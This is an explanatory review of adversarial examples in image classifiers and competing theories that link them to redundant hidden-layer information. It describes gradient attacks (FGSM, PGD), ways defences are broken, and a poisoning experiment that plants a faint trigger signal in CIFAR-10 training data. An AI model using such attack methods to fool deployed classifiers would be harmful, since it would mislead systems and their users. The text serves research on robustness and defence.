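# Redundant hidden-layer representations and adversarial vulnerability in deep neural networks

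## Hidden layers, adversarial examples and what counts as redundant

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Such networks classify images and speech accurately, but an attacker can make them give a wrong answer by changing an input so slightly that a person hardly notices. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. They have studied these examples since about 2013 and have partial defences against them, but they don't agree on an explanation. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) lists several competing ones.

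A network's hidden layers, which lie between the input and the answer, usually carry far more information about the input than the answer depends on. One explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that attackers exploit this excess. Other explanations attribute the vulnerability to features that training rewards, to layers that represent too many features in too few dimensions, or to networks that are too small to be robust. Researchers disagree partly because they use "redundant" for at least three different properties of a network.

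### What a hidden layer computes

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A hidden layer of 512 neurons turns each input into a vector of 512 activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. Training sets the weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. An algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what the hidden activations should represent. When a representation encodes some property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that property is called a feature, and it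 often corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space.

Cutting a classifier at any hidden layer gives two functions applied in sequence. In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) write this as f(x) = g(T(x)), where T is a feature extractor and g is a simple decision rule such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Because g receives the input only through T, two inputs with the same representation get the same answer. An attacker who wants a different answer therefore has to change the representation, which is why it makes sense to look for the weakness in T.

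### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Bhiksha Raj, who works on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, came across the effect by accident. In a lecture, *Adversarial attacks on machine learning systems*, Raj (2019) recalls that in 2013 a student's digit recogniser labelled a drawing of a monkey as a 2, and as an 8 once the smile was removed. The student then automated the editing. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute them for the input pixels, and the student used those gradients to adjust the picture while keeping the weights fixed. With small edits, he could make the recogniser label the monkey as any digit he chose.

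An image of a monkey has no correct digit, so the usual definition of an adversarial example is stricter. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start with an input x that the network classifies correctly. Another input z is an adversarial example if the network assigns it to a different class, z is a valid input (for images, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1), and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

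Distance means a norm of the change, and the choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Most experiments use two collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, with tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with larger images in a thousand. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use four norms and give the standard budgets for three.

| Norm | What it measures | CIFAR-10 budget | ImageNet budget |
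|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (maximum norm) | the largest change to any single number | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | the sizes of all changes added together | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ0 | how many numbers change at all | none established | none established |

An attack can stay within one of these budgets and exceed another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Shifting each number by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, stays within the ℓ∞ budget but moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 budget. Robustness under one budget also does not reliably carry over to another. A network that withstands faint changes spread over the whole image may do much worse against large changes to a few pixels.

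The definition also depends on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer the same, which nobody checks during an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in a small study with human viewers, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at the standard ℓ∞ budget. By that estimate, a perfect score on the benchmark would be suspicious, because a network as good as a person would score about 90%.

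### How an attacker finds the change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use simple arithmetic to explain why tiny input changes matter. If a neuron has weights w, adding a perturbation η to its input x changes the weighted sum from w·x to w·x + w·η. Under a maximum-norm budget, where no input number may move by more than ε, the attacker increases the sum most by moving each number by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect increases with n even though the budget stays the same. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 in magnitude and a budget of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 0.96, although no input number moves by more than about 3% of its range.

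A deep network is not linear, but over short distances it often behaves nearly so. The fast gradient sign method relies on this. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds ε times that sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the best-known example, which Raj also shows, an image classifier labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, which left the digits easy for people to read. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

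Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where the gradient sign method takes one large step. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL)]

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. For the maximum norm, this just means clipping any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the losses it reached were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

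### Adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

The same procedure serves the defender. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, and the attacks are computed afresh as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues express this as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes within the budget

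The inner part is an attack and the outer part is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a one-step version, with half the loss coming from clean digits and half from attacked ones. It cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network they trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked ones, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in a weighted sum.

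The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. Measured robust accuracy can overstate true robustness but never understate it, because a successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that input, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker searched badly.

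*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how large the overstatement can be. The researchers re-examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient obfuscation, which made gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples existed. Some of the seven included steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. With attacks adapted to each case, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscation.

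Obfuscation can be unintentional. Suppose a network multiplies all its output scores by 1,000. The ranking of the classes and the set of adversarial examples stay the same. But the probability of the top class now rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss but 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks.

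Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of obfuscated gradients: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks do not, or a larger budget, even an unlimited one, brings no more success. These signs help, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a network can pass every check and still appear robust because of obfuscation.

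Researchers now rely mostly on ensembles of attacks that fail for different reasons. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The first uses the usual loss, and the second uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's output scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack was tested on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One model had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second.

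AutoAttack remains the reference on RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. However, it tests each network at a single budget, and Scionis and colleagues show that the ranking depends on that choice. When they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. The benchmark is still informative for broad comparisons. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across the 98 networks that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. The best of them reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unattacked images, on which the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%.

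### Information, sufficiency and surplus

To ask whether a hidden layer carries too much, one needs a unit. Information theory supplies the bit. The entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and it measures how uncertain X is before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a choice among ten equally likely classes has about 3.32. The mutual information between X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

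A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information that the input holds about the label. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, state the condition as I(X;Y|T) = 0: for someone who already knows the representation T, looking at the input X as well does nothing to improve the prediction of Y. The condition is easy to meet, since the input itself satisfies it. A minimal sufficient representation also keeps nothing else about the input, which means that one can compute it from any other sufficient representation. (Raj's slides use "sufficient statistic" for this stricter notion.) Wang and colleagues turn the difference into a measure of redundancy:

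R = H(T) − H(Tmin)

Here T is a sufficient representation and Tmin is the minimal one. The formula assumes that activations take finitely many values. This always holds in computer arithmetic, but the result depends on the rounding precision.

To illustrate these quantities, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three independent fair bits, and let the label be x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they match. The third bit is irrelevant to the label. Raj uses this function, and Wang and colleagues use its negation, which is 1 if the first two bits match and has the same entropies.

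| Representation | Entropy | Sufficient? | Surplus R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 3 bits | yes | 2 bits |
| (x₁, x₂) | 2 bits | yes | 1 bit |
| x₁ XOR x₂ | 1 bit | yes | 0 bits |
| x₁ alone | 1 bit | no | not defined |

In the second row, the pair (x₁, x₂) has one surplus bit, which distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 0) from (1, 1), even though the label is the same in each case. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone holds this bit, and deleting either one makes the representation insufficient, since x₁ on its own, for example, carries no information about the label. Removing surplus therefore sometimes requires the layer to compute something different, because there may be no useless neuron to delete.

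The third row shows how strict minimality is, because the minimal representation here is the label itself. The same holds, up to relabelling, for any task in which the input fully determines the answer. If every CIFAR-10 photograph has one correct class, a minimal layer would carry 3.32 bits, while the raw image takes up 24,576 bits. Real photographs are far from random, so they contain less information than that, but nearly everything in the early layers of such a network is almost certainly surplus. Ordinary training does not guarantee that later layers discard it. Information bottleneck training tries to make them discard it by rewarding information about the label and penalising information about the input.

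A large R also does not show that the surplus is harmful, because R describes only what the layer contains, not how the decision rule g uses it. For example, if g gives x₃ a weight of zero, that bit has no effect on the decision.

### Three things called redundancy

In this debate, "redundancy" mainly means surplus information, the quantity R. Engineers more often use the word for duplicated information, where several neurons carry the same thing. If two neurons both compute x₁ XOR x₂, together they hold 1 bit, so the layer has no surplus, but either neuron could fail without loss. A layer of three neurons that carry x₁, x₂ and x₃ has two bits of surplus and no duplication.

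In his lecture, Raj blames one kind of redundancy for adversarial attacks but recommends using another as a defence. He cites an old experiment in which speech containing only frequencies above 1,800 Hz was as intelligible as speech containing only those below. He proposes running a speech recogniser on separate frequency bands and comparing the transcripts. An attack is likely to disturb some bands more than others, so disagreement between the transcripts would reveal it.

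A network has surplus capacity when it has more neurons or weights than it needs to compute its function. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) describes the common pattern, in which most weights help training find a good solution but are no longer needed afterwards. Pruning removes them by multiplying each weight by 1 or 0, with a limit on the number of 1s, while keeping the loss as low as possible. Surplus capacity need not carry any information. For example, adding a thousand neurons with all their weights at zero makes a network larger without changing the information in its representations.

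Conversely, a hidden layer can have no spare neurons and still carry information the task does not require, as XOR again shows. Consider a network with one hidden layer of threshold neurons, which output 1 if their weighted sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. One hidden neuron of this type is not enough to separate the two XOR classes, so a network that does it with two has none to spare. In such a network, one neuron computes "x₁ or x₂", the other computes "x₁ and x₂", and the output is 1 if the first is on and the second is off. The hidden layer takes the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The label has an entropy of only 1 bit. The remaining half bit distinguishes the input (0, 0) from the input (1, 1), which have the same label.

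Raj argues that only a "perfect" network, in which at least one layer produces exactly the minimal sufficient representation, can prevent adversarial attacks. Raj adds that nobody can know the minimal architecture for a given problem, and concludes that a sufficiently motivated attacker will always be able to exploit any practical network. Each of these claims is open to dispute. So is the move from the first to the second, because the first concerns surplus information and the second concerns surplus capacity. The two-neuron XOR network, for example, has the smallest architecture of its kind, but its hidden layer is still not minimal.

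## The view that unneeded features open the way to attack

Spammers were fooling classifiers long before anyone attacked an image recogniser. The spam filters of the early 2000s gave each word a weight and added up the weights in a message. Raj recounts how spammers beat them by padding advertisements for pills with harmless words such as "city", "feet" and "book", which are more common in ordinary email. A human reader skips the padding because it has no bearing on whether the message is spam, but the filter counted it, so enough padding outweighed everything else in the message. The trick worked even for senders who did not know which words the filter used.

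The same may be true of deep networks. If a network responds to a feature that the task does not require, an attacker can change that feature without changing the correct answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), in *Feature Squeezing*, call irrelevant features "the root cause of adversarial examples" and add that raw pixels give deep networks a needlessly large feature space. Two other papers, from 2016 and 2018, offer proofs of a version of the claim. Neither proof works as stated, though each contains something useful.

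### Two features, one of them unneeded

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is either 1 or −1 and determines the correct label. The second, x₂, is 0.1 when x₁ is 1 and −0.1 when x₁ is −1, but changing x₂ alone doesn't change the correct label. A classifier computes the score x₁ + 20x₂ and predicts the label from the score's sign.

On natural inputs the score is always 3 or −3, and the classifier makes no mistakes. But an attacker can turn a positive score negative by lowering x₂ from 0.1 to just below −0.05, a change of just over 0.15. A classifier that used x₁ alone would be equally accurate, and the attacker would have to change x₁ by more than 1 to cause an error.

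How large a change the attacker needs depends on the weight on x₂. The table gives the size that the change must exceed for several weights, first when the attacker may alter only x₂, and then when the attacker may alter both numbers and the change is measured by straight-line (ℓ2) distance.

| Score | Accuracy on natural inputs | Change to x₂ alone | ℓ2 change to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | no change works | 1.000 |
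| x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 100% | 10.1 | 1.005 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 100% | 1.1 | 0.778 |
| x₁ + 20x₂ | 100% | 0.15 | 0.150 |

A network can therefore extract x₂ without harm, provided that the later weights ignore it. A small weight even helps slightly, because x₂ carries a little evidence about the label and the best separating line uses it in proportion. Only a large weight makes the network vulnerable to attack. The four classifiers score about the same on a test set of natural inputs, so this kind of weakness can go unnoticed.

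### What the classifier sees and what the oracle sees

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, give the view its most general form. They compare the trained classifier f₁ with an oracle f₂, the process that generates the correct labels. For photographs the oracle is usually a group of people. For malicious PDF files it can be a sandbox, a program that opens each file on an isolated virtual machine and records what it does. Both the classifier and the oracle extract features and then apply a simple decision rule:

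f₁(x) = c₁(g₁(x)) and f₂(x) = c₂(g₂(x))

The function g₁ maps inputs into the classifier's feature space X₁, with distance measure d₁, and g₂ maps them into the oracle's feature space X₂, with distance measure d₂. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the oracle gives both the same label, the distance d₂ between their features in X₂ is less than δ₂, and the classifier gives them different labels.

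The important difference from the usual definition is that the limit applies to the oracle's features, not to the pixels. If people disregard the background when they read a handwritten digit, then any change to the background, however large, counts as no change.

A classifier is strong-robust if such pairs hardly ever occur:

P( f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ) > 1 − η

where η is a small number. The central result, Theorem 4.4, assumes that the classifier almost always gives the same answer to inputs that lie close together in its own feature space. Under that assumption the theorem says that a classifier is strong-robust if and only if, for all pairs of inputs,

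d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ implies d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′)) < δ₁

In words, whatever looks alike to the oracle must look alike to the classifier. (The paper calls this a "finer topology", but by its own definition of that term the relation runs the other way, so the inequality is the safer guide.)

Corollary 5.1 follows from the theorem and is the boldest statement of this view. If the classifier's feature space contains all of the oracle's features and at least one unneeded feature, the classifier is not strong-robust, no matter how accurate it is. Wang, Gao and Qi summarize the consequences in four cases.

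| Features the classifier extracts | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| some unneeded ones, with some needed ones missing | no | no |
| all the needed ones and some unneeded ones | no | yes |
| exactly the needed ones | yes | yes |
| only needed ones, with some missing | yes | no |

If the theory is right, the second row describes most deep networks. The theory would also explain why an attack built for one network often works on another, since networks that learn far more features than they need are likely to share some of the unneeded ones. In the paper's best practical illustration, which comes from computer security, an automated search disguised malicious PDF files from two detectors every time. Both detectors relied on superficial features, such as whether the file contained a long comment section, that have nothing to do with whether the file does damage.

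One direction of the theorem is sound. If two inputs look alike to the oracle, the condition ensures that they look alike to the classifier, and the starting assumption ensures that the classifier then gives them the same answer. But this argument depends heavily on the assumption, which for a fixed δ₁ means that practically no inputs lie within δ₁ of the classifier's decision boundary. The distance between inputs and the boundary is a large part of what a theory of adversarial examples has to explain.

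The other direction, that a strong-robust classifier must satisfy the condition, is false. The proof wrongly concludes that two inputs far apart in the classifier's feature space must get different answers, but two very different photographs of cats can both get the answer "cat". The first row of the two-feature table is a counterexample if the classifier extracts x₂ and gives it a weight of zero. Another is a classifier that answers 1 to everything, which the paper mentions as a trivial case of strong-robustness. It stays strong-robust however many unneeded features it extracts.

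Corollary 5.1 is therefore false as stated but easy to repair. If a linear decision rule gives an unneeded feature a nonzero weight, and the attacker can change that feature without limit, then the attacker can flip every answer. By this standard even the score x₁ + 0.1x₂ is vulnerable, because a change of 10.1 in x₂ does not affect an oracle that uses only x₁. An attacker with an ordinary perturbation budget, such as 0.5, would succeed only against x₁ + 20x₂. The claim that "one unneeded feature is enough" is thus close to true when the oracle measures the change, but when a norm measures it, the answer depends on the feature's weight and how far the feature can move.

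The last row of the four cases also looks doubtful, because it implies that a classifier can drop needed features and lose only accuracy. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* argues nearly the opposite, that networks are fragile because they use only some of the available features, or a compressed version of them. For inputs with d dimensions, this can cut their robustness to 1/√d of the best possible. The same factor can arise in a simple case where the input consists of d numbers, each a copy of the label (1 or −1). A classifier that reads one copy can be fooled by changing that number by more than 1, while fooling a classifier that adds up all the copies takes an ℓ2 change of more than √d. The extra copies make the second classifier harder to attack, even though they aren't needed for accuracy.

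Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that networks can also be vulnerable because they ignore too much. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. The correct answer then changes while the network's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A designer who removes features to prevent one kind of error may therefore make the other more likely.

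In experiments, Wang, Gao and Qi also shifted every pixel value of CIFAR-10 images by 10 of the 255 brightness steps. When they raised or lowered each value at random, a wide residual network (a standard image classifier) kept its clean accuracy of 95.3%. When they used the fast gradient sign method to decide which values to raise and which to lower, accuracy fell to 25.3%. The network is evidently very sensitive to changes in a few directions and hardly sensitive to changes in most others. This fits the theory but does not show that the sensitive directions are unneeded.

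To bring the classifier's feature space closer to the oracle's, they tried a method they called Siamese training, which penalises any difference between the features of an image and those of a randomly perturbed copy. At 8 brightness steps, this raised the accuracy of another CIFAR-10 network under attack from 26.2% to 73.2%. The 73.2% is hard to believe, since it nearly matches the best network on RobustBench although Siamese training uses no attacked images. The experiment used a single-step attack, and a stronger one would probably have lowered the figure a lot. On MNIST, where the researchers could compare the methods directly, Siamese training gained about one percentage point at 10 brightness steps and adversarial training about four. Gao later worked with Wang and Qi on DeepCloak, which deletes suspect features from a finished network.

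### One spare bit

Wang, Gao and Qi's theory is about which features a classifier extracts. *One Bit Matters* (2018), by a different Wang and four colleagues, restates the idea in terms of information. They start with a small network that computes whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, are equal. They then connect an irrelevant third bit, x₃, to its two hidden neurons through weights w₁ and w₂, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine possible settings, only w₁ = w₂ = 0 gives the correct output for all eight inputs.

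For the remaining settings, their table lists either four or six adversarial examples. Six cannot be right by their own definition, because x₃ has no effect on the four inputs in which it equals 0. But the conclusion is easy to confirm with the two-neuron XOR network described earlier. If x₃ is connected to both the "or" neuron and the "and" neuron, every setting except (0, 0) produces between one and three wrong answers. For example, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the "or" neuron is always on when x₃ is 1, so the network wrongly classifies 0 and 0 as different.

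Training this network on all eight inputs would remove the problem, but nobody can do this for a photograph with thousands of irrelevant numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a classifier as a device for erasing irrelevant bits. It learns to erase only the kinds that appear in its training data, and an attacker supplies kinds it has not learned to erase.

Their Theorem 1 states the idea formally. If a network bases its answer on a sufficient representation T and has adversarial examples, then T is not minimal. Equivalently, a network has no adversarial examples if T is sufficient and carries no surplus information. If that were true, designers would know to aim for such a representation.

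The proof constructs a new representation T′ with lower entropy than T. T′ is the same as T for ordinary inputs, but for each adversarial example it replaces T's features with those of an arbitrary clean input. This lowers the entropy because several inputs now share features that used to be distinct. The proof relies here on x log x always increasing with x, which is false for small x, but the error is harmless because merging the values of a random quantity never raises its entropy. If T′ is also sufficient, T was not minimal.

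But the proof never shows that T′ is sufficient. An arbitrary clean input may belong to any class, so an attacked photograph of a cat can end up with the features of a truck. At one point the proof assigns every attacked input the most common set of features, whatever its label. If attacked inputs make up any share of the data, T′ may well have lost information about the label.

A simple example shows that the gap is real. Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, let the label be 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let T(x) be the label itself. T has an entropy of 1 bit and is both sufficient and minimal, and the classifier is always right. But it gives different answers to 0.499 and 0.501, so the pair is adversarial under the paper's definition, which requires only a small distance and a change of answer. The definition that Wang, Gao and Qi gave two years earlier, which *One Bit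 Matters* cites, also requires that the correct label stay the same, so it excludes this pair.

A hidden layer with no surplus information can still be vulnerable to attack, as the two-feature example shows. The natural inputs there are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), which occur equally often. Suppose the hidden layer is a single neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + 20x₂. On natural inputs its output is the label, so the layer is sufficient and minimal, with 1 bit of entropy. If the first input is changed to (1, −0.06), the correct label is still 1, but x₁ + 20x₂ is −0.2 and the network gets it wrong. The layer's entropy does not reflect this error, because entropy weights each input by its probability, and the probability of (1, −0.06) is zero.

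A weaker version of the claim holds if the input fully determines the label and the attacked inputs belong to the data distribution, with their correct labels and with probability above zero. A minimal representation then amounts to the label, as in the XOR example. Two inputs with the same label therefore have the same features, and the decision rule assigns them the same class. If the network classifies a clean input correctly, it also correctly classifies an attacked input with the same label.

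The theorem is true, but its premises are demanding. A layer that is sufficient for such a distribution must already separate attacked cats from attacked dogs, which is most of what a defender wants. The theorem also doesn't support any conclusion drawn from surplus measured on clean images alone. Surplus is present wherever an attack of this kind succeeds, but it doesn't guarantee that such an attack exists.

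### What the entropy measurements found

Wang and colleagues support the theory with measurements, mostly of the inputs rather than the hidden layers. They estimated the entropy of clean and attacked images by several methods. The simplest method, maximum likelihood, gave the following results.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.741 | 9.595 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2.488 | 9.937 |
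| DeepFool | 4.844 | 9.675 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.094 | 9.621 |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for the smallest change that alters the network's classification. On MNIST, all three attacks raise the entropy a great deal, as expected, because the digits sit on a plain black background where almost any disturbance adds new pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack raises the entropy by only 0.026, or about 0.3%, and the average compressed file grows from 741.36 to 741.56 bytes. Photographs surely differ from one another by far more than that, so the suggestion to detect attacks by their entropy looks unpromising for careful attacks on natural images. A rise in entropy also doesn't show that irrelevant bits caused the error, because random noise raises entropy too and usually leaves the classification unchanged.

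Another experiment measured how many weights a small network needs to memorise its training set. The researchers took a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, set weights to zero at random and looked for the smallest number of remaining weights that could still fit the data. Attacked MNIST digits always required more weights than clean ones. This result again concerns the complexity of the attacked images, and the extra detail that makes them harder to memorise may not be what fools a network.

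In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of one image classifier with different proportions of attacked images and estimated the entropy of the features in the last convolutional layer. This entropy fell as accuracy under attack rose, for all three attacks and on both datasets, which is what the view predicts. The result is only a correlation, since adversarial training might lower the entropy and improve robustness separately. The researchers also calculated the entropy only for attacked images that fooled the network, so each version was measured on a different set of images.

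They recommend compressing the inputs as far as accuracy allows, reasoning that compression removes mostly noise. But they conclude that the only way to guarantee that no attack succeeds is to train on every possible input until the network makes no errors.

### Raj's argument that attacks are unavoidable

Raj, whom *One Bit Matters* thanks for advice, bases his own argument on the same theorem. He starts with the XOR function of x₁ and x₂ and adds a spurious third input. His training table omits two of the eight possible rows, those in which x₃ is 1 and exactly one of the other bits is 1. A learning algorithm can fill in the missing rows in four ways, only one of which is correct. If it picks any of the others, an attacker who takes an input such as (0, 1, 0) and sets x₃ to 1 may get a wrong answer, even though the correct answer has not changed.

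The number of wrong possibilities grows extremely fast with the number of spare bits. Suppose that training covers only the inputs in which every spare bit is 0. With one spare bit, 4 inputs are missing, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in their outputs. Only one way is right however many spare bits there are, but the total rises to 4,096 with two spare bits (12 missing inputs) and about 268 million with three (28 missing inputs).

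Raj then applies the argument to hidden layers. Suppose that two features at layer k are enough to compute the answer. If the layer produces a third, the layers above it receive a spurious input, as the XOR learner did, and an attacker who can shift that feature can exploit it. Raj therefore claims that only a "perfect" network, with at least one exactly minimal layer, is safe, and that practical networks will stay exploitable because nobody can know their minimal architecture.

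The counting shows that a network could learn the wrong function, but not that training tends to produce it. A vast number of functions fit any training set and disagree elsewhere, with or without spare inputs. If training selected among them at random, networks would do no better than chance on ordinary new photographs, but they classify these very well. Training therefore strongly favours some functions over others, and an argument about attacks must account for which ones it favours.

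The condition for a "perfect" layer is also a problem. If it has to hold only on natural data, it is too weak, because the one-neuron layer in the two-feature example meets it and still fails under attack. If it has to hold for every input that an attacker could submit, it comes close to restating the goal. Any network that answers all those inputs correctly has such a layer, its output, however much surplus its earlier layers carry. The two-neuron XOR network, for example, has half a bit of surplus in its hidden layer but answers all four of its possible inputs correctly, so no attack can succeed.

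This also weakens the last step of Raj's argument. He may be right that finding the smallest network for a task is hopeless, but a designer might still be able to keep the weights on unneeded features small without finding it. The two-feature table suggests that this would be enough against an attacker with a limited budget.

### Sensitivity outside the data

A better-supported version of the view considers how strongly a network responds to changes along directions in which natural inputs barely vary, instead of measuring surplus information. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately added such a response to networks and showed how much harm it can do.

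Their simplest construction applies to a linear classifier with weights w. Suppose there is a direction u, of length 1, in which natural images do not vary at all, so that u·x = 0 for every natural image x. Replace w with

w′ = w + k·u

for some large number k. Every natural image keeps its score, because the added term contributes nothing. But the distance from each image to the decision boundary is its score divided by the length of w′, and that shrinks towards zero as k grows. The researchers tried this on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. As they raised k from 0 to 100, its error rate on the test set stayed at 2.0% while the change needed to fool it became smaller and smaller.

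Tanay and colleagues' second construction modifies a deep network for MNIST, where the top left pixel of every digit is black. They add one neuron to each hidden layer to pass along the value p of that pixel, and at the output they add k·p to the score for the digit 0. Natural digits have p = 0, so their classifications don't change. But an attacker can get any digit classified as 0 by slightly brightening the pixel. If the score for 0 is 10 below the leading score and k is 1,000, increasing p by just over 0.01, or about three brightness steps, is enough.

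This is the clearest counterexample to Theorem 1 of *One Bit Matters*. The added neurons are 0 for every natural image, so they have zero entropy. They leave the surplus R of every layer unchanged, and a minimal layer stays minimal. Yet adding them removes almost all of the network's robustness.

Few datasets contain a pixel that never changes, so for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the researchers instead used the 32 directions in which the images vary least. They altered only the first layer's weights.

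| SVHN network | Test accuracy | Median ℓ2 change that fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 1.5 |
| Altered | 92.0% | 0.067 |

The change made the network about 22 times easier to attack without affecting its test accuracy. The researchers also planted a similar weakness through the training data. They added a signal too faint for people to see to 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled those images with a chosen class. A modern convolutional network learned to respond to the signal.

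The results prove that sensitivity to unneeded directions is sufficient for adversarial examples and that measuring accuracy does not reveal this sensitivity. Because these networks were constructed to be vulnerable, the results do not establish whether ordinary training produces the same sensitivity.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer evidence that something like it is widespread. For each class they study the set of all inputs to which a network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

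(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal in all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images in a class it is about 10. The network's idea of a cat thus takes in an enormous range of images that look to people like static, and any photograph of a dog is likely to have some of them nearby.

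Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes. The most robust network's classes still had a dimension of about 250, and its samples began to resemble the right animal for only a few classes. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires bringing the dimension down to the human level. However, the method itself probably produces part of the correlation. The samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and their dimension stays high, so a high dimension may be mainly another sign that small changes fool the network. Salvatore and colleagues' supporting calculation, in which points lie nearer to a higher-dimensional ellipsoid, does treat dimension as the cause, but it is a toy model.

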